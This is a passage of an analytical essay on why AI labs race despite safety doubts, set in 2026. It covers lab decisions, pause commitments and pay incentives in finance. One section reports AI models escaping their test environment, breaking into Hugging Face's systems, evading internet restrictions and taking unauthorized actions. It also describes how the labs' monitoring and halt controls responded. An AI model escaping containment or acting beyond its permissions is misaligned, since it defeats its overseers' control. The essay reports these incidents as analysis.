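Better preparation by the board would not have changed the planned share sale or Microsoft's job offer, which both gave staff strong reasons to want Altman back. It would also have taken time, and Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the process if he heard of it. The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost so quickly, but they don't show that a competent board would have found it easy to keep Altman out.

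### Pressure that doesn't come from a boss

Employees, a business partner and investors overruled OpenAI's board. These groups can put pressure on any lab leader, including one who can't be fired.

Staff can leave for a rival, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers at other labs packages worth more than $100 million. Anthropic's listing was expected to make its average employee worth over $40 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If a voluntary slowdown cut the share price by a quarter, that employee would lose $10 million. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission, and that Anthropic now asks job candidates what they would do if its shares became worthless.

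Wealth can also make staff more independent. An employee with $40 million in shares she can sell doesn't need her job, so she can resign over safety more easily than a colleague who depends on a salary. The pressure to keep the share price up is therefore likely to be strongest before employees can sell.

Investors without votes can still refuse to invest. Sutskever explained the problem at the trial: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on the change. SoftBank had no seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but gave that up after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

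Customers, recruits and investors can quickly compare labs using public rankings, most of which rank models on capability. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on many public tests. Rankings also influenced Meta, even though nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a popular ranking based on users' votes. It placed second, but the version Meta released to the public did far worse.

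Financial results are judged the same way. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz explained why this was disappointing, attributing it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

These pressures resemble the first explanation because outsiders compare labs with their peers, but they fit the second in that they depend on rivals not slowing down. Employees can threaten to leave a slow lab only if a faster one will hire them, and customers can switch only if somebody sells a better model. If a rule slowed every lab equally, most of this pressure would disappear, even though staff and investors would still judge their leaders.

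### Founders whom nobody can fire

Fear of dismissal doesn't seem to be the main reason that leaders go ahead, because those with secure jobs don't hold back more than the others. Zuckerberg and Musk have more control over their companies than Pichai or Altman have over theirs, and they compete at least as hard. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

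On this evidence, exposure to dismissal explains very little of the difference between leaders, but five companies are too few to settle the question. Founders also don't get voting control at random. Those who insist on keeping it may be unusually competitive or confident, and might have raced even harder if they had also feared for their jobs.

Personal wealth doesn't explain the leaders' behaviour well either. Altman received no OpenAI shares in the restructuring, and his company moves as fast as the others. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding. A founder with $20 billion of shares who keeps the pledge would have $4 billion left. If caution halved the share price, she would have $2 billion, which would hardly change how she lives. But it would also cost her chosen charities $8 billion, so even an unselfish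 founder has a financial reason to keep going. Wealth matters more for staff, because a fall in the share price could decide whether they ever have to work again.

Status and the wish for control are harder to rule out as motives. Altman testified that Musk had sought control of OpenAI and wanted that control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was the defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so he had strong reason to describe Musk that way, and Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's safety mission. Sutskever, who has worked closely with several of these people, said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of human-level AI will most likely be very good at power. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get there, and compared the choice to choosing between politicians. If he is right, competition selects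 people who want to lead even without pressure from a board.

A wish for control and the second explanation can often lead to the same actions. The day after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side, including both Amodeis, was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. An ambitious founder would have liked to run both labs, and so would a frightened one, because a merger removes a competitor and fewer labs mean less danger in Gan's model.

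The second explanation best fits the founders who say they fear AI. It applies even to founders who have no boss, and it matches what Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, when it had a commercial reason to sound committed to growth. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This explanation isn't needed for Zuckerberg, because the doubts he has voiced are about wasting money, not safety.

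By contrast, a leader who mainly wants to be first should oppose a rule that slows every lab whenever his own is behind. Within a day, leaders at Musk's xAI backed Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, although xAI was trailing and a slowdown would have made it harder to catch up. Their support is only slight evidence for the second explanation, because agreeing with an essay committed them to nothing.

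## What labs did when they had safety doubts

Leaders can agree with an essay without giving anything up, so the decisions their labs made when caution required a sacrifice are better evidence of what motivates them. For five of these decisions, there are records of what people inside the labs knew and what rivals were doing at the time.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

In 2021 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that could talk fluently about almost anything, but it also made up facts and could repeat prejudices from its training text. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers behind Google's chatbots, wanted to let outsiders use them. Executives turned them down several times, at least once because a chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to The Wall Street Journal. Both men left that year and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

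OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, staff at a Google company meeting asked whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who ran AI research, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a start-up did and had to move more cautiously, CNBC reported. Within days, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January it reported that they were setting up a "green lane" to speed products through fairness reviews. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on its LaMDA language model, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the next day.

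Some Google employees who tested Bard thought it wasn't ready. Bloomberg reported that one called it "a pathological liar", and that another got scuba diving advice that would probably have caused serious injury or death. Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed AI products for harm, overruled a risk assessment in which members of her own team had advised against release. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who chose a limited, experimental launch. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

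Bard had the same kinds of fault in 2023 that LaMDA had in 2021. But if LaMDA had embarrassed Google in 2021, the company would have been wrong alone, whereas by March 2023 it would have been wrong together with OpenAI and Microsoft, a much safer cell in Omar's table. Of the five decisions, this one fits the peer-comparison explanation best.

Investors also seem to have judged Google against its rivals. On 8 February reporters noticed that an advert for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value that day. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing had also contained errors, including misstated figures from a retailer's accounts, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall. Investors were probably less concerned about the error in the advert than about Google seeming to be behind.

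Still, Google's earlier caution may not have been mainly about safety. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that a chatbot's answer cost roughly ten times as much as an ordinary search. Chatbot answers also left less room for adverts, so keeping LaMDA in the laboratory protected a very profitable business until Bing threatened to take its customers. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months despite its errors, which may also have shown Google that the public was more forgiving than Dean had feared. Because the worry was mostly about false answers and embarrassment, the case is weak evidence of how a lab behaves when its leaders fear a catastrophe.

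### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, in December 2023. It had to apply the rules under pressure in spring 2024. It presented its new model GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit the catastrophic-risk tests into only one week, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. A member of the testing team agreed that the timing had been tight but thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners", but that the launch had been stressful for staff.

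The Wall Street Journal also reported in September that safety staff had been working 20-hour days, and that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August safety report rated the persuasion risk "medium", just above the threshold for that rating, and the other catastrophic risks "low". OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a model rated medium, so if that rating was right, a longer test would have led to the same decision.

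OpenAI couldn't have known this when it chose the date. Suppose 5 per cent of new models have a serious flaw, and a month of testing finds 90 per cent of those flaws while a week finds 60 per cent. A lab that tests for a week will release a flawed model 2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a lab that tests for a month. The shorter test makes a flawed release four times as likely, yet 98 launches in 100 still go well, and after each of them the executives who pushed for speed look sensible. Longer testing does seem to help in practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted someone who had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's previous big model, as saying that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

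In this case the testers had doubts, but the executives who made the decision may not have shared them. That fits the explanation that leaders' doubts are weak, at least about this model. The hurry is hard to defend on the grounds that slowing down alone achieves nothing, because a two-week delay would have lost OpenAI some headlines but not its position among competitors. No worse actor was going to gain dangerous power by releasing a voice assistant first.

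The Financial Times reported that by 2025 some testers were getting days where they had once had months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. The family of a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, after long conversations with GPT-4o, has argued in court that the model's rushed launch contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The disputed week of tests checked for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, so more of the same tests might not have found the kind of danger the family describes.

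### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any such reduction and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

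OpenAI had warned two months earlier that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download and alter. OpenAI would soon need expensive safeguards, just as it became plausible that a competitor would skip them.

The clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because refusing to help a terrorist through ChatGPT protects few people if he can download a model without safeguards. It makes much less sense for accidents. A rival's failure to contain its agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to escape, and two badly contained systems are more dangerous than one. The clause applied equally to the framework's risk categories, including AI that improves itself.

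The promise to stay more protective than the rival also leaves room for much weaker safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 dangerous requests in 100 and the careless rival's block 50. OpenAI could drop to 60 and still keep its promise. Other labs could measure themselves against the same rival. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger someone else had already created. The least careful lab could therefore lower the standard for everyone, without any of the others thinking of itself as reckless.

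In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building human-level AI first. By 2025, the company was planning for what to do if its rivals were careless.

This decision is the clearest expression of the argument that slowing down alone does not help, because OpenAI wrote it into its rules before any particular product was at stake. OpenAI made the conditions public, which counts slightly against the view that it just wanted an excuse, although the company itself would decide whether it had met them. But when the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold applied in 2026, OpenAI required stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it rated Astra "Critical", meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own.

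### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Ordinary competition was not grounds for breaking this commitment, but Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had already created the danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause.

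Anthropic argued in the new text that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe: "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This reasoning is close to Amodei's case for taking part. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

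Anthropic also had reasons that had less to do with rivals. The results of model tests had often turned out to be too unclear to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to act. And no company could meet the policy's strictest security requirements, which were meant to keep out the best-resourced state hackers, without a government's help. Anthropic chose to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and to publish regular reports on its risks. It could in principle have kept the promise instead and accepted that it might soon have to stop.

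The company was growing very fast and had raised $30 billion earlier that month at a valuation of $380 billion. A binding promise to stop would have been awkward for investors who had just paid that price, but this doesn't show that they asked for the change.

Kaplan's claim is too strong if Gan's model is roughly right, because in that model one lab slowing down alone would help a good deal. This result comes mostly from assuming that each lab causes a third of the danger, but Anthropic can't easily reject that assumption while also arguing that its own care makes a large difference.

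TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If two closely matched labs sincerely made this promise and each thought the other was slightly ahead, neither would have to delay, even if both believed the risk of catastrophe was significant. Model rankings change every few weeks, and a lab's view of its own position depends on guesses about what its rivals haven't released.

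In August 2026 Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its original policy would also have allowed it to continue with adequate safeguards, but the company had since given up the duty to stop if they were inadequate.

Critics brought up the change again on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the withdrawn promise. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns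 for AI safety, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

People with such different views can agree that a company is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do, and the statement contains no new evidence from inside Anthropic. The complaint about the promise is fair, though. A commitment to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the company and rivals are carrying on, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because it had come to expect that situation. The decision fits the second explanation better than any other evidence about Anthropic. It also makes it harder to believe, as many early admirers did, that the company could be relied on to act on its fear when nobody else would.

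Criticizing labs for withdrawing a promise to pause may discourage other labs from making one, because a lab that never promised can't be embarrassed by breaking its word. But if critics didn't object when labs withdrew them, promises to pause would be worthless.

### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in publicly embarrassed the company. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, which had no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities.

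OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for good results) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post.

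Anthropic had said four days earlier that it didn't need to pause, so OpenAI was stopping while its closest rival carried on. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also halted parts of its work after incidents of its own, but had resumed most of them by the start of September. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

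OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the first pause. On 20 September a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites over the summer.

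| | Pause announced in August | Pause in September |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | The attack on Hugging Face and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability | A model in training reached the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What carried on | Smaller-scale training, with safety work first in line to resume | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
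| How long | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | At most 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

The wider halt in September lasted about six days if it began only when OpenAI announced it. Even if it began earlier, the two main pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifteenth of the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI paused until it had fixed its containment, then resumed work towards the same goal.

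#### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not put a figure on the cost. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 30 November its leaders said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A company has good reason to describe its own restraint as expensive, but some of the cost is clear, since 北京商报 reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run that had reached the internet and would start a new one from scratch.

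The lasting safeguards may well set research back more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model it monitors. On a fixed budget, a lab can therefore do about a sixth less of this work, which over a year is like losing two months. The estimate covers only work that OpenAI monitors in this way and varies a lot between tasks, but a sixth of even part of a lab's research is a serious loss each year.

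There is little sign that customers left. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was so heavy in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity. ChatGPT kept running throughout, so most users would have noticed a pause only if it had delayed the next model.

#### Why it could stop alone

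OpenAI paused twice in one summer and autumn and was still among the leaders afterwards. These pauses contradict the strong claim that any lab that stops while its rivals continue will fall behind.

They fit a narrower version of the argument quite well. The danger came from OpenAI's own systems, so stopping them removed it, whatever Anthropic did. The same is true in the two-lab example when a second release adds danger of its own. Most of what Amodei fears in the longer run is different, because the danger comes from how capable everyone's AI becomes, and one lab pausing for two weeks hardly changes that.

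Peer comparison also helps to explain the pauses, and here it favoured caution. Investigators had traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI alone, so no other lab shared the blame. If OpenAI had carried on as before and a second attack had followed, its leaders would have been far worse off than after a short delay.

Staff were another source of pressure. In November 2023 employees had threatened to leave OpenAI unless the board brought Altman back, and now there was a risk that they would leave if he went too fast. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

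This evidence counts most against the explanation that leaders' doubts are weak, at least for doubts about the lab's own systems. A company that was only pretending to worry could have fixed the security flaw quietly and kept its training runs going. But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again, so the pauses show that its leaders will accept a delay of weeks, not whether they would accept a delay of a year.

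### Nine hours in September

The second pause came eight days after the leaders of four rival labs called for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

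Amodei's essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside the labs, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Musk endorsed the essay in three words and Hassabis endorsed its direction, but the leaders were not agreeing to the same thing, and nobody named a speed or a date.

The quick agreement looks like the copying that theories of herding describe. Before Amodei wrote, a leader who called for a slowdown risked looking timid or behind. By the evening, Hassabis would have stood out more by keeping silent than by agreeing. The agreement may still be sincere, since people often wait until it is safe to say what they think.

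There is better evidence that the leaders already wanted a joint arrangement. Siddiqui reports that, at a staff meeting before the essay appeared, Altman had discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival labs. 虎嗅网's *曾经拼命加速的AI巨头，终于开始怕AI了* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been talking privately since July about a body to set industry standards. If the companies had only been feigning concern in public, they would have had little reason to spend two months on private talks.

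The talks had not produced an agreement, because the three leaders disagreed about who should have the power. Amodei wanted a government able to block an unsafe release. Hassabis preferred something like the American stockbrokers' system, in which an industry body regulates its members under official supervision. Altman was willing to let the leading labs begin without the government. Each plan would also give the companies that designed it influence over later competitors, so the talks are consistent with commercial motives as well as fear.

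Politics also mattered. The midterm elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Leaders who wanted to avoid a crackdown could also have been frightened.

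That night David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. His demand for evidence was reasonable, although he ignored the argument that a joint slowdown achieves more than one lab slowing down alone. OpenAI's pause eight days later doesn't really meet that demand, because it was prompted by an incident rather than the essay.

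### What the stock market punished

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3 per cent, those of its rival AMD by 4 per cent, and those of the memory makers Micron and Sandisk by about 5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The wider market fell much less. The News International reported a 0.5 per cent fall in a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported a 1 per cent fall in the index itself.

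Shares in Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, which buy the chips, were rising on Monday morning while Nvidia's fell (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*). One would expect this if investors thought a slowdown would reduce chip orders, hurting the sellers and saving the buyers a lot of money.

Martin sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive for labs not to slow down, but share prices only modestly support this view. Alphabet owns one of the four labs whose leaders had just endorsed slower progress, yet its shares were rising. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded. Market pressure reaches them indirectly, because Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic and a weak market makes it harder for any AI company to raise money.

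Investors probably didn't expect much of a slowdown either. If they thought a real one would cut Nvidia's value by a third, a fall of 3.3 per cent would mean the essay had made a slowdown seem about ten percentage points more likely to them. The one-third figure is invented, and other news also moves prices, but the market should have fallen much further if investors had believed the four leaders. Two months later, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares.

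We also can't learn much from that day about how investors would treat a lab that slowed down by itself. The leaders had called for everyone to slow down, in which case no lab would lose customers to a faster one. An investor who welcomed that might still sell shares in a company that slowed down alone.

### What had changed by early December

OpenAI made the clearest changes. During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to set out structured evidence of safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its strongest models now train without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Outside assessors began work at the company in November.

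All of this makes it safer to train powerful models and may slow training a little, but it doesn't limit how powerful the models become. Amodei called for slower improvement, and the labs had mostly produced proposals for achieving it. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the labs would find it hard to agree.

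On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal, which was that labs agree not to cross a shared limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

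The labs don't measure loss the same way. A model predicts text in fragments called tokens, and as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict. Suppose one lab's model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and another lab's model splits it into 170 tokens with an average loss of 0.58. Both total about 99, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second seems to have gone far past a limit of 0.68 that the first hasn't reached. The labs could correct for this by counting loss per word, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements.

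Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. The Rupture Brief reports that he published the company's own loss curve and noted that the labs' numbers can't be compared, because each lab tests on its own private code. His deeper objection was that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so a cap on it would lead labs to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The whole difference came from later training, which the cap wouldn't have limited.

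Both of Kaplan's objections seem right, but they would also suit a company that didn't want the limit. The proposal also seems right but would suit its proposers, since a crude version would make Anthropic appear to reach the ceiling first. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman repeated the call for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they named no outside body to check whether labs kept to them. A measure that required their own lab to stop first would better test whether they sincerely wanted a common rule.

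## Does changing pay and evaluation change behaviour?

If comparison with peers leads people to act against their own risk judgments, changing the comparison should change their behaviour. There is a fair amount of evidence on this, because fund companies measure their managers' performance in different ways and governments rewrote the rules on bankers' pay after the 2008 financial crisis. Much of the evidence is discouraging, and none of it comes from AI labs.

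### New yardsticks for fund managers

The sceptical manager trailed her benchmark for three years while AI shares rose, then caught up when they fell in the fourth. If her employer had judged her only at the end of that fourth year, she would have had no shortfall to explain. Longer evaluation periods should therefore protect people who bet against a boom. But *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2019), which covered more than 4,500 funds, found little evidence that any particular pay arrangement led to better results. An early draft, *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (2016), had reported that funds with performance-based pay did better later, especially when the pay depended on a longer record. Longer evaluation periods also can't stop clients from withdrawing their money after one bad year.

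An employer could compare managers with a share index instead of with their rivals. For *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (2024), Evans, Gómez and colleagues collected the pay disclosures of 1,043 American share funds from 2006 to 2012. About 21 per cent paid managers for beating their peers, 29 per cent for beating an index, and the rest for both.

Managers whose pay was tied to their performance against peers conformed less than those paid for their performance against an index, which is the opposite of what we would expect if peer comparison were the main cause of conformity. General market movements explained 2.4 percentage points less of the variation in their returns, and they strayed slightly further even from the average of their own peer group. They also outperformed the managers paid against an index by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year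 before fees, depending on the measure.

Evans and colleagues explain this with a model. Managers compared with the S&P 500 can remove most of the risk of that comparison by copying the index, since its holdings are public. They can't see what rival managers know or are buying today, so those compared with their peers have to do their own research to keep up. But companies chose these contracts, and peer comparison was more common where investors were sophisticated and quick to react to results, so managers at those companies might have been more active under any contract.

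The finding counts against the idea that measuring performance against an index instead of peers would stop herding. It matters less for AI labs, which can see their rivals' products and copy them.

Some contracts pay managers only if they beat their peers. In Roche and Sahuguet's model of such contracts, *Strategic Asset Allocation under Peer Group Benchmarks*, tougher competition leads managers to take more risk and choose more varied strategies. A bonus for beating peers can therefore encourage managers to gamble instead of copying each other.

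### A laboratory test of bonus rules

A manager with an absolute target, such as a return of 5 per cent a year, isn't judged against anybody else. She can ignore a boom as long as she can reach 5 per cent without it. If the target is too high to reach without the boom, she has to gamble.

Three Bank of England researchers and a colleague at the London School of Economics (LSE) tested the effect of targets in an experiment on bonus rules (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, 2019). The participants were 392 LSE master's students, according to the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates (*Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?*, 2019).

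Each student first chose one of six assets in which to invest an imaginary inheritance. Nobody earned anything for this choice, which served to show how much risk the student liked to take. The students then chose from the same six assets as investment managers at an imaginary bank, this time for a real cash bonus. The researchers had randomly divided them into three groups:

- The first group earned a bonus in proportion to any gain and lost nothing if the asset lost money.
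- The second group had the same bonus with a cap on it.
- The third group had malus, which meant that they lost the bonus if the asset failed in the following period.

The students with the plain proportional bonus chose high-risk assets more often for the bank than they had for themselves. Those with a cap or malus chose them less often than the proportional group, as regulators would have hoped.

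In a later task, the researchers paid the bonus only if the return beat a high target. All three groups became more likely to choose high-risk assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The official summary, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (2018), adds that a target based on other people's performance also weakened the effect of the cap and malus.

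An invented example shows why a target can undo the effects of both the cap and malus. A bank manager chooses between two assets. The safe one has a 95 per cent chance of gaining £2 million and otherwise loses £1 million. The risky one has a 40 per cent chance of gaining £6 million and otherwise loses £5 million, so the bank loses £600,000 on it on average. The manager's bonus is 1 per cent of any gain. The cap limits the bonus to £30,000, and malus cancels it if the asset loses money the next year, when the odds are the same. The table gives the manager's expected bonus.

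| | Safe asset, no target | Risky asset, no target | Safe asset, £5 million target | Risky asset, £5 million target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional bonus | £19,000 | £24,000 | £0 | £24,000 |
| Bonus with a cap | £19,000 | £12,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| Bonus with malus | £18,050 | £9,600 | £0 | £9,600 |

The cap and the malus each make the safe asset the better choice for her unless there is a target. The safe asset can never earn her anything under the target, so she then picks the risky one under every rule.

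The cap also reduced effort. In another task, students could reveal up to 24 extra assets by solving tedious sums, one asset for each correct answer. In the capped group, 19.3 per cent didn't attempt a single sum, compared with 8.8 per cent of the proportional group and 6.8 per cent of the malus group. The capped students tried 8.8 sums on average, compared with 11.5 in the proportional group, according to the poster *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*. A banker who can't earn more by finding a better project may not look for one, and careless screening also creates risk.

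Harris, Tanaka and Soane examined comparison with peers more closely in a second experiment, with 253 participants. Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on beating the others than when it depended only on their own results. The cap and malus reduced risk when there was no comparison, but reduced it much less when there was. Participants took less risk when they could earn the bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

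This is good evidence that peer comparison can change what people do, and that removing the comparison works better than keeping it and adding restrictions. But it shows people taking risks to get ahead, while the first explanation is mostly about people who keep pace with a crowd they think is wrong. The students were also playing for small sums, and a bad choice couldn't end anyone's career.

### Banks found ways around the rules

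The students had to accept the contracts they were given, but banks can change how they pay their staff. From 2014 the European Union, which then included Britain, limited the bonuses of bankers who took significant risks to 100 per cent of their fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agreed. If a banker earned a £500,000 salary and a £1.5 million bonus, her bank could comply, with shareholders' agreement, by paying her a £700,000 salary and a £1.3 million bonus. She would still receive £2 million.

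*Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reviewed the evidence on the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses and found no study that clearly showed a fall in excessive risk-taking, though the data were too limited to rule one out. Colonnello and colleagues found that banks raised the fixed pay of top executives who were over the limit enough to keep their total pay unchanged. Risk-adjusted performance at EU banks got worse after the cap was introduced. Sakalauskaite and Harris found a similar shift towards fixed pay at major British banks between 2014 and 2019. After someone's bonus approached 200 per cent of their fixed pay, their fixed pay grew faster and their bonus more slowly, while their total pay kept up with that of colleagues. Only about 4 per cent of bonus recipients were that close to the limit, so the cap made little difference to most of them.

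Higher salaries may make a bank less safe, because it can cut bonuses more easily than salaries in a bad year. Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023.

Banks can get around malus and clawback too. Thanassoulis and Tanaka showed in a 2018 model that a bank can restore a manager's appetite for risk by making the bonus rise faster than the return. In the example above, malus made the safe asset worth £18,050 to the manager and the risky one £9,600. If the bank doubles the reward for a £6 million gain to £120,000 and changes nothing else, the risky asset is worth £19,200 to her and she chooses it again.

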